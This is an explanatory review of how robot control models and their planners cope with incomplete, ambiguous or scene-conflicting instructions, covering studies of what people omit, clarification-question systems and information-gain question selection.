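# How general-purpose robots should handle instructions that are incomplete or conflict with the scene

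## How general-purpose robots take instructions

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical jobs on request, in homes, warehouses and other places that nobody has arranged around it. Unlike a conventional factory arm, which repeats a motion that an engineer programmed, it receives an instruction such as "Put the mug in the dishwasher" and has to work out the motion from those words and what its cameras show. People talk to robots much as they talk to each other. They leave things out, use descriptions that fit several objects, and rely on beliefs about the room that may be out of date. How the robot can handle such instructions depends a good deal on the program that controls it, since some programs can reply to the user and others can only move the robot.

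### From a sentence to a movement

A robot policy is the program that produces the robot's movements. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes a policy as a mapping from a person's intent and the robot's current observation to an action. The intent is usually a line of text. The observation consists of camera images and readings from the robot's own body. According to *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), these readings typically include the position, speed and torque of each joint, the pose of the hand and how far the gripper is open.

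Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Engineers build them by taking a model pretrained on a very large set of images and text and training it further on recordings of robots at work. Robot recordings are expensive to make, so it helps that the pretrained model can already recognize a mug in a photograph and connect it with the word. Some VLAs divide each continuous motion into numbered steps and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Others start from random noise and refine it over several passes into a smooth trajectory.

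Policies often output an action chunk, a short run of consecutive movements that the robot carries out before the policy delivers the next run. Xu and colleagues credit chunking with steadier and faster control. Its drawback is that the room keeps changing while the robot computes and moves. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that designers who let the robot move and compute at the same time must decide when a new observation should override movements already under way. The policy receives the instruction again with each new set of images and produces another chunk, without a separate step for checking the instruction.

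A world-action model is a policy trained to predict future video as well as actions. For each chunk, the model takes in recent images, the robot's state and the instruction, and produces video along with the movements that should bring it about (*EVO-WAM*, 2026), whereas a VLA produces only the movements. Developers use the predicted video in different ways. In the "imagine-then-execute" design that Zhang and colleagues describe, one model generates images of the task as it should unfold and another works out movements to match, so an error in the images can carry over into the movements. Other designs generate video and movements together. Some models predict future images only as an extra training task (*Encoded but Not in Control*, 2026).

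### What a policy learns from

Both kinds of policy learn largely by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images, joint readings and movements, and someone attaches a sentence describing the task. Learning from such recordings is called behavioural cloning. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, write the policy as π(a | o, l), the probability of an action a given an observation o and an instruction l. In its simplest form, training adjusts the policy to maximise the average of log π(a | o, l) over all recorded moments. The movement the demonstrator made at each moment should then become a likely output whenever the robot sees that view and receives that sentence.

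Faulty instructions rarely get into a collection of recorded demonstrations, because each instruction is paired with a recording of the robot carrying it out. An operator told to put a mug in the dishwasher cannot demonstrate the task in a kitchen without a mug, so nothing is recorded. An annotator who writes the instruction after watching a recording describes what the arm did, and so names an object that was there and a goal that the arm reached.

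Adding more sentences to the same recordings does not change this. Chen and colleagues thought the usual labels were too formulaic and imprecise, so they had AI models split the recordings of one existing dataset into smaller pieces and describe each piece in several styles. This turned 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and nearly two million commands, some as specific as "move left". The new commands are much more varied, but each still describes something the robot in the recording did. Many collections also show only one task per scene, and engineers commonly cut out moments when the arm does not move.

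Under this formula, a policy outputs a movement even when the instruction is bad. For any instruction l, π(a | o, l) is a set of probabilities over movements that add up to one, so a policy that receives an instruction about a nonexistent mug will still output some movement. It may stay still, but it cannot ask which mug the user means. Its behavior is extrapolated from cases in which the instruction had no such problem. The policy also does not learn from the episode by itself. Gao and colleagues separate execution, in which new images change the robot's next action, from training, which changes the policy. A user's correction therefore won't carry over to the next day unless someone has retrained the policy or given the system a memory.

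### Policies with a planner above them

The simplest way to use a policy is to give it the user's sentence directly. A VLA usually cannot answer, even though it started out as a model that produces text, because of how it was trained. NEO-VLA, a policy from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime Research and Ropedia, lost its ability to understand and generate text when it was fine-tuned on robot actions alone, according to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026). Mixing in general image-and-text exercises preserved nearly all of that ability and raised the model's success rate in randomised simulated scenes from 10.7% to 69.4%. Policies that can only move are still the normal case, but this limitation is partly a result of how engineers choose to train them.

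The alternative is to put a planner above the policy. The planner is a vision-language model that takes in the user's instruction and the scene, then sends short commands to the policy. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the planner takes l and o and produces an intermediate command g, and the policy takes g and o and produces the movements. For the mug, g might be "open the dishwasher", then "pick up the mug", then "place the mug on the upper rack". Because the planner outputs text, it can also address the user. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes such a planner, which outputs only text, converses with people and leaves all motor control to a VLA. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, adds that the planner tracks the task until it is done. The same announcement introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test that measures, among other things,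 whether a planner can predict that a task is impossible and whether it asks for human help when it is uncertain.

The policy limits how useful the planner above it can be. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a robot had to put a toothbrush on a towel, but the policy reached for the wrong object when given the command "move to toothbrush". The planner had a record of its earlier commands and the images that followed, so it switched from the object's name to image coordinates. Coordinates can also single out one of several identical objects, which a name cannot do, but the policy must have learned to follow them, and ordinary VLAs have not. Using a planner also means that errors can occur at two levels. The planner may pass on a faulty instruction without detecting the problem, and the policy will then produce movements for it as it does for any other command. Or the planner may choose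 a sensible command that the policy carries out on the wrong object.

The main developers now supply parts for both arrangements. Google DeepMind released its current VLA on 10 November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable so far. The company pairs it with an embodied reasoning model that does the planning (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page). A day earlier, NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, an open world-action model. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports an average success rate of 71% over 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. Other AI agents can act as the planner by running the model's skills in sequence through a programming interface. Physical Intelligence makes the π series of policies. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presented a recent one in April 2026, and in October the company opened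 its latest models to outside developers for fine-tuning and for use over the internet (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Its older models π0 and π0.5 are openly available, so independent tests often use them.

### Rollouts and success rates

Researchers test a policy by having it attempt tasks in simulation or on a real robot. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that end with the objects where the instruction specified.

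Robot policies now get very high scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. NEO-VLA, a small model by current standards, averages 95.3%. But Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoboLab* that developers usually fine-tune their policies on demonstrations from LIBERO's scenes and then test them in nearly identical ones, so a high score shows little about how a policy copes with an unfamiliar setting.

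DROID is a large dataset of demonstrations on real robots, and a "DROID policy" is one trained on it. RoboLab, which Yang and colleagues built at NVIDIA, tests such policies in a realistic simulation that they were not trained in. Its benchmark has 120 household pick-and-place tasks, and results on it correlate with results on real robots. The scores are much lower than on LIBERO. The best policy in the study, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of rollouts overall and in 13.5% on the most complex tasks, while NVIDIA's older GR00T N1.6 reached 7.2% overall. Newer models will do better, but these policies usually failed even when the instruction was sound and the task was possible in principle. A robot that leaves a mug untouched after a faulty instruction may therefore have simply reached for it and missed.

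Success rates also don't show what happened along the way. In one of the RoboLab rollouts, the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put in an orange that nobody had mentioned. It eventually got the jug in, and the rollout counted as a success. Yang and colleagues therefore log events such as grasping the wrong object, and award partial scores for completed steps. Faulty instructions are a more basic problem for this kind of scoring. If an instruction calls for a mug and there is none in the room, no arrangement of the objects counts as success, so a tester has to decide in advance what the robot should do instead.

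### One instruction and the ways it can go wrong

"Put the mug in the dishwasher" is clear in a kitchen with one dirty mug on the counter and an empty dishwasher. Small changes to the kitchen or the wording produce each of the main kinds of faulty instruction.

| Kind of fault | What is wrong | With the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | The instruction leaves open the object, the destination or the goal | "Put the mug away", with no word about where |
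| Ambiguous | A description fits more than one object | Two mugs are on the counter |
| Conflicting with the scene | The scene is not as the instruction assumes or requires | No mug is in view; the mug is already inside; the dishwasher is full of clean dishes; the mug does not fit |
| Self-contradictory | No outcome could satisfy every part of the instruction | "Put the mug in the dishwasher and leave it on the counter" |
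| Absent | There is no instruction | The user has said nothing, or the text field is empty |

The usual terms for the top two rows are *underspecified instruction* and *ambiguous reference*. A mismatch between the instruction and the scene is a *state conflict*, and an instruction that assumes something untrue has a *false premise*.

These categories overlap. Even the clear version of the request is strictly incomplete, because it does not specify which rack the mug should go on or which way up, but hardly anyone would want a robot to ask. If there are two mugs on the counter, the request could count as having a false premise, since "the mug" suggests that there is only one. Calling it ambiguous is more practical, because the user can resolve it with a single word.

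The state conflicts differ considerably. If no mug is in view, there may be none, or there may be one behind the kettle. If the mug is already in the dishwasher, the robot has nothing left to do. If the mug does not fit, the obstacle is physical, and the robot may discover it only by trying. A dishwasher full of clean dishes differs from the other cases because the robot could still follow the instruction exactly, but doing so would put a dirty mug among clean plates. To recognize this problem, the robot needs to know what dishwashers are for and whether this one has already run.

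A robot has six possible responses to a faulty instruction:

- Act on the best reading. Of two mugs, it takes the one with coffee stains.
- Look first. It turns its camera or looks behind the kettle before it settles on anything.
- Ask. "The blue one or the white one?"
- Propose a substitute. "The mug is too tall for the rack. Shall I put it in the sink?"
- Decline and give the reason. "There is no mug here."
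- Keep still. It makes no movement and waits, for example because nobody has asked for anything.

These responses can follow one another, as when a robot looks behind the kettle, finds two mugs there and then asks. *Abstention* means not carrying out an instruction, and instead asking, reporting a problem or refusing. A policy without a planner can only act, stay where it is, or look around if its demonstrations included that. To ask, propose or explain, the robot needs either a planner or a policy that has kept its ability to use language.

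## What people leave out of an instruction

An underspecified instruction leaves open something that the robot must settle before it can act. Requests such as "help me" or "clean this up" are extreme cases, as Xu and colleagues point out, because they omit what to do, where, how and when. Most requests omit less than that. The gaps are of three kinds:

- *What to do.* "I need room on this table" expresses a wish. The listener has to work out that some things should leave the table, and where they should go.
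- *Which objects and places.* "Put the mug away" has no destination. "Put the mug in the bin on the left" has one, but the listener must look at the scene to find it.
- *How the job divides into steps.* "Put all the fruit in the bowl" may mean five separate trips for the robot's arm, and the sentence describes them as one.

In each case the user normally has a definite result in mind, and another person in the room would usually infer it correctly. A phrase that fits two bins equally well is a different problem, because a person might also choose the wrong bin.

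### Why people leave things out

Speakers who omit these things are being cooperative, not careless. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) described talk as a cooperative effort and set out maxims that speakers generally follow. His maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. He compared this to two people mending a car, where the one who needs four screws expects the other to hand over four, rather than two or six.

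Grice had doubts about the rule against giving more information than needed, because the extra information might only waste time. But he also noticed that listeners tend to assume extra detail has a point. A person who hears "pick up the mug with your right hand and put it in the dishwasher" will wonder why they shouldn't use their left. Grice wrote his maxims for the exchange of information and added that they would need to be broadened to cover directing other people's actions, as instructions do.

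How much information an instruction needs to include depends on the listener. An adult who knows kitchens needs very little, so an instruction that is clear to a person can leave out details a robot needs.

What people leave out also depends on what speaker and listener already share. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) put a screen between the two students in each of eight pairs and gave both students the same 12 abstract figures. One student described the figures in order so that the other could arrange a matching row, and each pair did this six times. The describers used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. One describer began by calling a figure "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended by calling it "the ice skater".

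The short phrase worked because both students remembered the long one. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that speakers and listeners try to minimise their joint effort. Listeners can ask for more whenever a description falls short, and they did so on 36% of the figures in the first round and 3% in the last. Earlier experiments they cite found that people shorten their descriptions this way only if the listener can reply. A robot policy on its own usually cannot reply or remember what the user called an object yesterday, but the user may well talk as if it could.

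### What fifty people wrote

In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how much people omit when they ask for a physical task. Fifty college students who had never worked with robots watched videos of a simulated robot completing 15 tasks, from putting a banana in a bowl to tidying up toys. For each video, the students wrote what they would say to another person to get the same result, in any form they liked. This produced 750 instructions.

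To score the instructions, Xu and Wu divided each task into events. An event has three components: an action, an object and a destination, which can be a place or a final state. A task with K events therefore has 3K components. A component scores 0 if the instruction omits it, 1 if the instruction mentions it but the listener must look at the scene to know what it refers to, and 2 if the instruction states it directly. Two AI models proposed the scores and two people checked them. Three ratios follow:

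- Coverage = (components scoring 1 or 2) / 3K
- Groundedness = (components scoring 2) / 3K
- Decomposition = J / K, where J is the number of separate manipulations that the instruction expresses

Coverage is the share of the task that the instruction mentions at all, and groundedness is the share that a listener could work out from the words alone. The difference between them is the share that the listener has to work out by looking at the scene.

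Suppose the task is to move a banana and an apple into a bowl. It has two events, each with an action, an object and a destination, which makes six components. "Put the banana and the apple in the bowl" states all six directly, so coverage and groundedness are both 1. It uses one verb for both placements, so J is 1 and decomposition is 1/2. "Put the fruit away" states the action for both events (two components scoring 2), but the listener has to look to see what fruit there is (two scoring 1), and no destination is given (two scoring 0). Coverage is then 4/6, groundedness is 2/6 and decomposition is still 1/2.

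| Instruction | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the banana in the bowl, then put the apple in the bowl" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Put the banana and the apple in the bowl" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Put the fruit away" | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The students' instructions changed a great deal as the tasks got longer:

| Events in the task | Words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
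|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Two | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Three or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The students gave instructions only 1.7 times as long for tasks with at least three times as much to do. They still mentioned most of the content, but they left the listener to identify the objects and, above all, to work out the steps. In the longest tasks, they expressed about one of every five manipulations the robot had to perform.

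People left out steps selectively. When the steps had nothing in common, 63% of the instructions listed them one by one. When a simple rule covered them, such as putting all the black things in the bin, only 12% did. For tasks with an obvious purpose, like clearing up, 55% of the instructions stated the purpose and left out the actions. This roughly fits Grice's maxim, since people omit steps when the listener can easily reconstruct them. The evidence for the 63% is limited, though, because all three tasks of that type involved the same banana and the same Rubik's cube.

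The students were also young, wrote instead of speaking, and had just watched the job being done. Xu and Wu had them address a person because people who think they are talking to a robot may become more literal. The results therefore show how people would like to talk to a household robot, though they would probably talk differently after it had misunderstood them.

### What each omission costs a robot

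Xu and Wu then tested how policies handle such instructions on the 120 simulated household tasks of RoboLab. For each task, they had a language model write several versions of the instruction, each with a particular kind of omission. Twenty other people tried to tell the generated versions from the students' own sentences and were right 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. For comparison, every task also had a full version that stated each action, object, destination and step in the style of the DROID training data.

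π0.5 performed best of the three policies they tested. These are its results over ten rollouts for each task and type of instruction:

| What the policy has to work out | Success | Success with everything stated | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object or place a description refers to | 35.2% | 38.0% | 2.8 |
| The action, from a stated outcome ("The banana should be in the bowl") | 33.5% | 38.0% | 4.5 |
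| The objects and places, which are missing | 26.9% | 38.0% | 11.1 |
| The goal, from a stated intent ("I need room on this table") | 22.8% | 38.0% | 15.2 |
| The steps, when one verb covers several objects | 15.9% | 23.5% | 7.6 |
| The steps, from a phrase such as "all the fruit" | 13.1% | 23.5% | 10.4 |

π0.5's performance drops only a little when it has to look something up in the scene. Xu and Wu credit the policy's underlying image-and-text model, which can already connect a phrase like "the bowl on the left" with part of a picture. Performance drops much more when π0.5 has to infer something missing from the instruction, and it drops most when the missing part is the goal.

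The last two rows cover only tasks with several steps, which are harder to begin with, so their losses look smaller than they are. π0.5 succeeds about 44% less often on these tasks when the instruction uses a phrase like "all the fruit", and 40% less often across all tasks when the instruction states only the intent. This is a problem for users, who rely more on the robot to work out the steps when a job is longer. The other two policies, π0-FAST and NVIDIA's world-action model Cosmos3-Edge, lost fewer points but showed the same pattern.

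In the table, π0.5 still succeeded in 26.9% of rollouts when the instruction gave an action but no object or destination. The instruction didn't mention the banana or the bowl, so the policy must have relied on the scene or on what it usually did in training. Success after a vague instruction is therefore weak evidence that the policy understood it.

Yang and colleagues had made a simpler comparison, giving a default, a vague and a specific instruction for each task. π0.5's overall success rate was 28.0% with the default wording and 15.3% with the vague wording. In one scene, the policy took 8.9 seconds to carry out "Take all the bananas out of the bin" and 20.1 seconds for "Take the bananas out". It never finished "Empty the grey bin", although all three instructions had the same goal.

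Yang and colleagues ask too much when they argue that a truly generalist policy should perform about equally well however the user phrases the task. Their instruction "Put the vegetable in the wood bowl" is a fair test if the onion is the only vegetable on the table. But their vague version of "Put the red hammer and black hammer in the left bin" is "Sort some of the tools", and no listener could recover the original task from that. Another vague instruction differs from the default only in having "a orange" instead of "an orange". The fall from 28.0% to 15.3% therefore mixes instructions the policy should have understood with ones too vague for anyone to identify the task. Xu and Wu's version is more informative because it separates the kinds of omission.

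NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* reports that vague instructions consistently led to failures in RoboLab, but that very detailed ones sometimes lowered performance too. The likelier reason for the second result is that policies learn mostly from short commands, and a long description of a "flat, beige colored plate" is unlike anything in their training. Grice's worry that listeners will look for the point of extra detail probably does not explain it.

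### When nothing is missing

Many of π0.5's failures with fully explicit instructions must come from ordinary clumsiness. But Xu and Wu found that some depended on how the commands reached the policy, which they call the execution gap.

Xu and Wu gave the policies fully explicit commands for the tasks with several steps, either all at the start or one at a time, with each new command given only when the previous step was complete or its time had run out. The commands were the same in both conditions, but all three policies did better with one at a time. π0-FAST improved the most, from 8.2% to 19.5%. They attribute the difference to the DROID dataset, in which most commands describe a single action, so a paragraph of instructions is unfamiliar even when every sentence in it is clear.

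The arm's position also mattered. After putting a banana in a bowl, the arm is still over the bowl, and few training recordings begin there. When Xu and Wu returned it to its starting position before each new command, π0.5 gained another 11.8 percentage points, while Cosmos3-Edge gained only 5.8. Xu and Wu suggest that predicting video along with the movements helps a world-action model handle an unusual starting position, but they tested only one such model.

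These gains are probably larger than those a robot would get in a real kitchen. The simulator tracked when each step was complete, and the time spent moving the arm back did not count against the policy. A real robot has to judge from its cameras whether the banana is in the bowl, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### Whether users or robots should adapt

Xu and Wu conclude that general-purpose robots should adapt to how people communicate, so that people don't have to learn how to command them. NVIDIA similarly considers a robot that needs precise wording to be of limited use outside the lab. Two obvious replies are that users could learn to give short, explicit commands, or that a planner could rewrite whatever they say.

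There are good reasons to consider training users. People adjust to their listeners all the time, as the pairs with the abstract figures did, and Xu and Wu expected their own students to do the same with a robot. The policies also performed best with short commands given one at a time. A warehouse worker who needs the same ten commands every day can reasonably be expected to learn them.

Learning which wordings work is much harder in a home, mainly because a policy that can only move gives the user little feedback. When π0.5 misses the banana, the user cannot tell whether the wording or the gripper caused the failure. Telling a wording that works 38.0% of the time from one that works 22.8% of the time would take roughly 140 attempts with each, by the usual statistical standards. A user who lists every step and waits for each to finish is also doing much of the work that the robot was supposed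 to do.

A planner is the more promising answer, because the short commands it sends to the policy could supply the missing information and also narrow the execution gap. But Xu and Wu did not test one. They derived their explicit commands from a recording of the finished task, so the commands contained no planning mistakes. Their results indicate what these policies could gain from a planner that made no mistakes, and even then the policy would still drop objects.

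The alternative is to improve the policy itself. Xu and colleagues describe ThinkAct, a policy that infers the intended target from the scene and checks it before acting. Training on more varied language has had mixed results. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) found that current VLAs largely ignore the instruction. Extra training raised success from 0% to 90% when it covered a single task, but only to 28% when it covered many. π0.5 already predicts its own subtasks, which according to Xu and Wu reduces the harm from unstated steps but does not eliminate it.

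It is reasonable to demand that a robot as a whole adapt to people, since the user does not care whether the planner or the policy works out that "all the fruit" means five trips. But neither program can find a destination that is missing from both the instruction and the scene. If someone says "put the mug away" in a kitchen the robot hasn't seen before, the robot has to rely on what it knows about kitchens or ask, as a human helper would often have to.

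## Descriptions that fit more than one object

An ambiguous reference describes an object without singling it out, as when a user says "the mug" and two mugs are on the counter. This differs from a missing detail, as in "put the mug away", where the user doesn't describe the destination at all.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases in a test of robot planners. "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" is an ambiguous reference if the table holds several blocks that the robot can tell apart. "Move that over there" is underspecified if nobody is pointing and no earlier conversation explains it. "Hand me my favorite drink" depends on the user's taste. The phrase may fit exactly one drink on the table, but the robot can't tell which one by looking. Once it has learned the answer, it can reuse it, whereas "the mug" may mean a different mug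 each time. The planners did worst on ambiguous references, stopping at only 2.6% of them.

### When it matters which one the robot takes

When several objects fit a description, the robot should pick one at random only if the user wouldn't mind getting any of the others. If a user asks for a cup and there are six identical clean cups on the shelf, the robot should take any of them, because asking which one would waste the user's time. But it shouldn't pick at random between two mugs on the counter if one belongs to a colleague.

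When a description fits several objects, their appearance doesn't show whether it matters which one the robot picks. Two mugs from the same set can look identical even if one holds somebody's half-finished coffee, and a red and a blue mug may be interchangeable to a user who just wants tea. The wording gives a weak hint, since "a cup" leaves the choice to the robot and "the cup" suggests that the user has one in mind. The robot also needs to know who owns the objects and how much harm a mistake could do, since confusing two white boxes is trivial if they contain tea bags but dangerous if they contain medicine.

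Sometimes an instruction is clear, but the robot can't see well enough to tell which object it describes. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, distinguish this problem from ambiguity about what the user wants. In one of their scenes, the user asks for the first volume of a book, and two volumes with the same title lie on the table. The robot can find the right one by moving its camera until it can read the volume marker, but moving the camera wouldn't help it learn which of three medicines a user wants.

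### Detecting that several objects fit

AmbResVLM, which Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025) present in *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, is a vision-language model fine-tuned to work through a fixed sequence of steps:

1. List the objects that the instruction mentions.
2. Compare the list with the image and output whether the instruction is ambiguous, with an explanation.
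3. If it is ambiguous, write a question for the user.
4. Update the list from the user's reply.
5. Output the position of each object in the image, for a robot policy to use.

The model is poor at the second step. Chisari and colleagues tested it on an equal mix of ambiguous and clear instructions. They measured precision, the share of flagged instructions that were ambiguous, and recall, the share of ambiguous instructions that the model flagged. On photographs of an office and a kitchen, precision was 0.48 and recall 0.78. A program that called every instruction ambiguous would get 0.50 and 1.00. In simpler simulated scenes the model reached 0.52 and 0.97, which implies that it flagged about nine in ten of the clear instructions. KnowNo, an earlier method that uses the probabilities a language model assigns to possible actions, did about as badly even with a correct list of the objects.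 Chisari and colleagues call this a bias towards asking when in doubt, but a detector that flags nearly every instruction doesn't help a robot decide when to ask.

AmbResVLM's results look much better in the robot experiments, where it raised the average success rate over three household tasks from 69.6% to 97.1%. The baseline had learned each task from five demonstrations and didn't let the user choose which object it used. If the demonstrations showed a blue cup, it usually went for the blue cup even when the user wanted the yellow one. About four-fifths of the improvement comes from such trials. The experiments therefore show that AmbResVLM can find the object a user specifies, but they are weak evidence that it asks when it should.

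Better detection seems possible. *CLUE* (Abrini and Chetouani, 2026) uses a vision-language model's attention, which measures how strongly the model connects each word with each patch of the image. When two apples are in view, the attention map has two peaks for "the apple" but only one for "the red apple". A small network uses this map to estimate the probability that the instruction is ambiguous. On AmbResVLM's real photographs, a version of CLUE that answers yes or no, without the map, reached a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.64. However, in CLUE's simulated training scenes, any request for a duplicated object is labeled ambiguous, so CLUE would probably flag the six identical cups as well.

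### Separate modes for asking and acting

Detecting an ambiguity is useful only if the robot can wait and ask about it. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that switches between asking and moving based on signals from a small planner, which reads the instruction and the image. If the planner signals that the instruction is ambiguous, the arm stays still and the planner writes a question. After the user answers, the planner makes the instruction specific, for example by changing "Put the fruit on the plate" to "Put the apple on the plate". It then checks whether there is an apple and signals either to act or to refuse. Only the signal to act starts the separate motor model that moves the arm.

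Lin and colleagues first trained the planner on 1,150 dialogues that a larger model had generated from images of the tasks. They then froze the planner and trained the motor model, along with an adapter connecting the two, on 410 demonstrations. When they instead kept training the planner during this second stage, it completely lost its ability to ask questions, much as NEO-VLA lost its use of language.

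They tested the system on a real arm with 11 tasks, such as pouring from one of three cups, and 20 trials of each:

| System | Instruction received | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-to-Clarify | Ambiguous | 82.7% |
| π0 | Clear | 79.1% |
| Planner 36 times larger, with π0 | Ambiguous | 78.2% |
| π0-FAST | Clear | 39.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA | Clear | 20.5% |
| The same large planner, with preset movements | Ambiguous | 8.6% |

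With 220 trials per system, the differences among the top three could easily be due to chance. The more useful finding is that a small planner can match a far larger one at this job. When Lin and colleagues gave Ask-to-Clarify the clear instruction from the start, its success rate hardly changed, so the dialogue caused few failures. But the training dialogues covered the same kinds of task as the test. The main trials also all began with an ambiguous instruction, so a robot that always asked a question would not have scored lower for it.

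### Learning to ask in a home seen only in part

A robot in a home may not know that there are several cups until it has visited several rooms, whereas on a tabletop it can see all the candidates at once. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a task called Ask-to-Act that addresses this problem. A simulated robot receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home that it sees only through its own camera. The user wants one particular cup, so the robot has to find the cups and identify the right one by asking as few yes-or-no questions as possible about appearance, location or size.

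The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward at each step is:

r = 10 · (task completed) + 2.5 · (subgoal reached) + (1/K) · (useful question) − 0.05 · (question over budget) − 0.01

Each bracket is 1 if the event happened at that step and 0 otherwise, and K is the smallest number of questions that can identify the object. Judging whether a question is useful is the difficult part. For example, "Is it on the table?" is useless if all the cups are on the table. Ramrakhya and colleagues gave a language model a full description of each training home and the wanted object, and had it list the good sequences of questions in advance.

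These success rates are for homes the robot had not trained in. The harder set also contains new forms of ambiguity that take more questions to resolve.

| Approach | New homes | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a matching object at random | 37.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of about 40,000 generated examples | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no questions allowed | 33.7% | 22.4% |
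| Reinforcement learning, no reward for questions | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o with a complete written description of the home and worked examples | 96.2% | 94.7% |

A robot that could not ask questions did no better than chance, as expected if the instruction really leaves the choice open. Allowing questions wasn't enough, because the model also needed a reward for asking good ones. The last row suggests that the reasoning is fairly easy when a model has the location of every object. When GPT-4o had to find the objects by exploring, its success in new homes fell to 61.8%, even though it still received error-free text describing what it found.

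The trained robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed in new homes. Versions allowed to ask more questions succeeded more often, but that doesn't show whether the extra questions were worth the user's time. The simulation carried out every chosen movement perfectly, so a real robot would do worse.

### Choosing which question to ask

A good question rules out as many candidates as possible. The standard measure is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from hearing the answer. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability that a candidate is the one the user wants. With N equally likely candidates this comes to log₂ N bits. The information gain of a question is

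IG = H − Σ p(v) H(v)

where p(v) is the probability of answer v and H(v) is the entropy that remains after it.

Suppose the counter holds a large blue mug and three small mugs, one blue, one white and one red. The robot starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty.

| Question | Possible answers | Expected uncertainty left | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which colour?" | Blue leaves two mugs; white or red leaves one | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
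| "Is it blue?" | Either answer leaves two mugs | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| "Large or small?" | Large leaves one mug; small leaves three | ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |

The robot should ask what colour the mug is, then ask about size if the answer is "blue". This takes 1.5 questions on average. A robot that looks only one question ahead can choose a worse question. For example, "Is it blue?" has a higher information gain than "Large or small?", but it always requires a second question. Starting with size takes 1.75 questions on average, because one colour question then separates the three small mugs.

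The calculation also assumes that the wanted object is among the candidates and that the robot can use whatever the user says. In one of Liu and Yang's trials, the medicine the user wanted was outside the camera's view. The robot offered a choice between two objects it could see, the user picked "the white object on the left", and the robot selected the wrong medicine. In another trial, the robot could only ask the user to confirm one object at a time. It asked whether the user meant the object on the right with a colourful pattern. The user replied with the name of the medicine, which should have been enough to identify it, but the robot asked the same question again.

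### Questions that people can answer easily

Information gain doesn't measure how easy a question is to answer. A user in another room may remember that the mug is blue but not know whether it counts as large. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to list each candidate's colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations, then computes the information gain of asking about each attribute. If several attributes tie for the highest gain, the system asks about the one that people find easiest to recall.

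The ranking comes from a survey of 1,200 people, who looked at a picture of an object, closed it and ordered the attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Text and colour generally came near the top and size came last. If the four mugs were a large and a small one in each of two colours, asking about size or colour would gain 1 bit of information either way, so the system would ask about colour, which ranks higher.

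Terashima and colleagues compared three kinds of question on scenes in which one well-chosen question is enough. Online participants answered them and ranked them by ease, with 1 as the best rank:

| How the question is chosen | Object identified | Average rank for ease |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, with ties broken by ease | 88.5% | 1.36 |
| Model writes any question it likes | 79.4% | 2.67 |
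| Model picks one attribute to ask about | 73.7% | 1.97 |

People found the single-attribute questions easier than the free-form ones, but their answers to them identified the object less often, so ease alone is not enough. The comparison didn't include a system that used information gain without the ease ranking, so it can't show how much the ranking adds. Part of the new system's advantage may come from its wording. For one set of books, it asked "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?", while the single-attribute version asked only which colour the user wanted. The new system also uses the ranking only to break ties in information gain, so it would choose a question about material over an easier one about colour even if the gain were only slightly larger.

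### Staged ambiguity and helpful answerers

The main objection to this research is that it makes asking too easy. Researchers arrange the scenes so that a question is needed, and the answerer knows the intended object and replies helpfully. In Ask-to-Act, the answerer is a language model with complete information about the home. Real users may give vague or wrong answers, or get tired of questions.

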